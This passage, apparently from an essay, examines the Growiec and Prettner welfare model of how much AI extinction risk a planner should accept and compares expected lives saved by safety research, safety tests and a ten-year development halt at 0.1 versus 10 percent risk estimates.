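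At the preferred θ of 1.5, with welfare discounted by 3 percent a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28 percent. An estimate of 0.1 percent is below that limit, and an estimate of 10 percent is far above it. But the limit is 45 percent when θ is 1 and about 0.001 percent when θ is 2. If θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 0.2 percent, the limit is 0.08 percent, so even a risk of 0.1 percent is too high.

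The published results depend just as much on another implied assumption, that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, as though someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1. With θ at 1.5, these people already have 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that wealth can ever bring, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from faster growth. The table shows the results of the same formulas if people consume 50 times the survival level instead.

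| Aversion to risk (θ) | Acceptable risk as published | Acceptable risk at 50 times the survival level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

We therefore can't use the model to decide whether 0.1 percent is an acceptable risk. Its limits on acceptable risk also apply to the risk of extinction *given* an AI takeover. Someone who gives takeover a 10 percent chance and extinction 0.1 percent overall must put the risk given takeover at about 1 percent, more than three times the published limit of 0.28 percent. The model also leaves out any lives that AI might save by curing diseases. Counting those lives would make the planner more willing to take the risk.

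Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. With θ at 1, she would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year after the takeover, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. For a 0.1 percent chance, their formula gives about 2 percent a year. Two percent of the world's present consumption is more than a trillion dollars a year. They cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Unlike the planner's payment, though, spending on real safety research isn't guaranteed to work.

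### Where 0.1 and 10 percent call for different policies

The number matters most for measures that require large sacrifices. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in twenty of those deaths, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. The table uses that assumption to compare three imaginary measures, and it counts only people alive today.

| Measure | Share of extinction risk removed | Lives lost through delay | Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.1% | Expected lives saved if the risk is 10% |
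|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that causes no delay | 5% | 0 | 400,000 | 40 million |
| Safety tests that take two months | 10% | 500,000 | 800,000 | 80 million |
| A ten-year halt | 50% | 30 million | 4 million | 400 million |

Research and tests save more lives than they lose at either estimate, though the tests only barely do so at 0.1 percent. The halt breaks even at 0.75 percent, so it is worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 0.1 percent. People who estimate 1 or 20 percent should therefore support it, while people who estimate 0.1 or 0.5 percent should oppose it. Giving weight to future generations would lower the break-even point, perhaps far below 0.1 percent.

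The estimate may also depend on the safety measures people take. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted, we can ask how likely an asteroid is to destroy us if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. A forecaster may say 0.1 percent because she expects a lot of safety work. If a government cancelled that work because the risk was so low, her estimate would no longer apply.

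People also disagree about what each measure would do. A halt could raise the risk if it let less careful developers catch up, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to raise it. A halt with that effect would do more harm if the risk were 10 percent than if it were 0.1 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent but expects a halt to raise it should therefore oppose one, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and expects a halt to halve it should support one.
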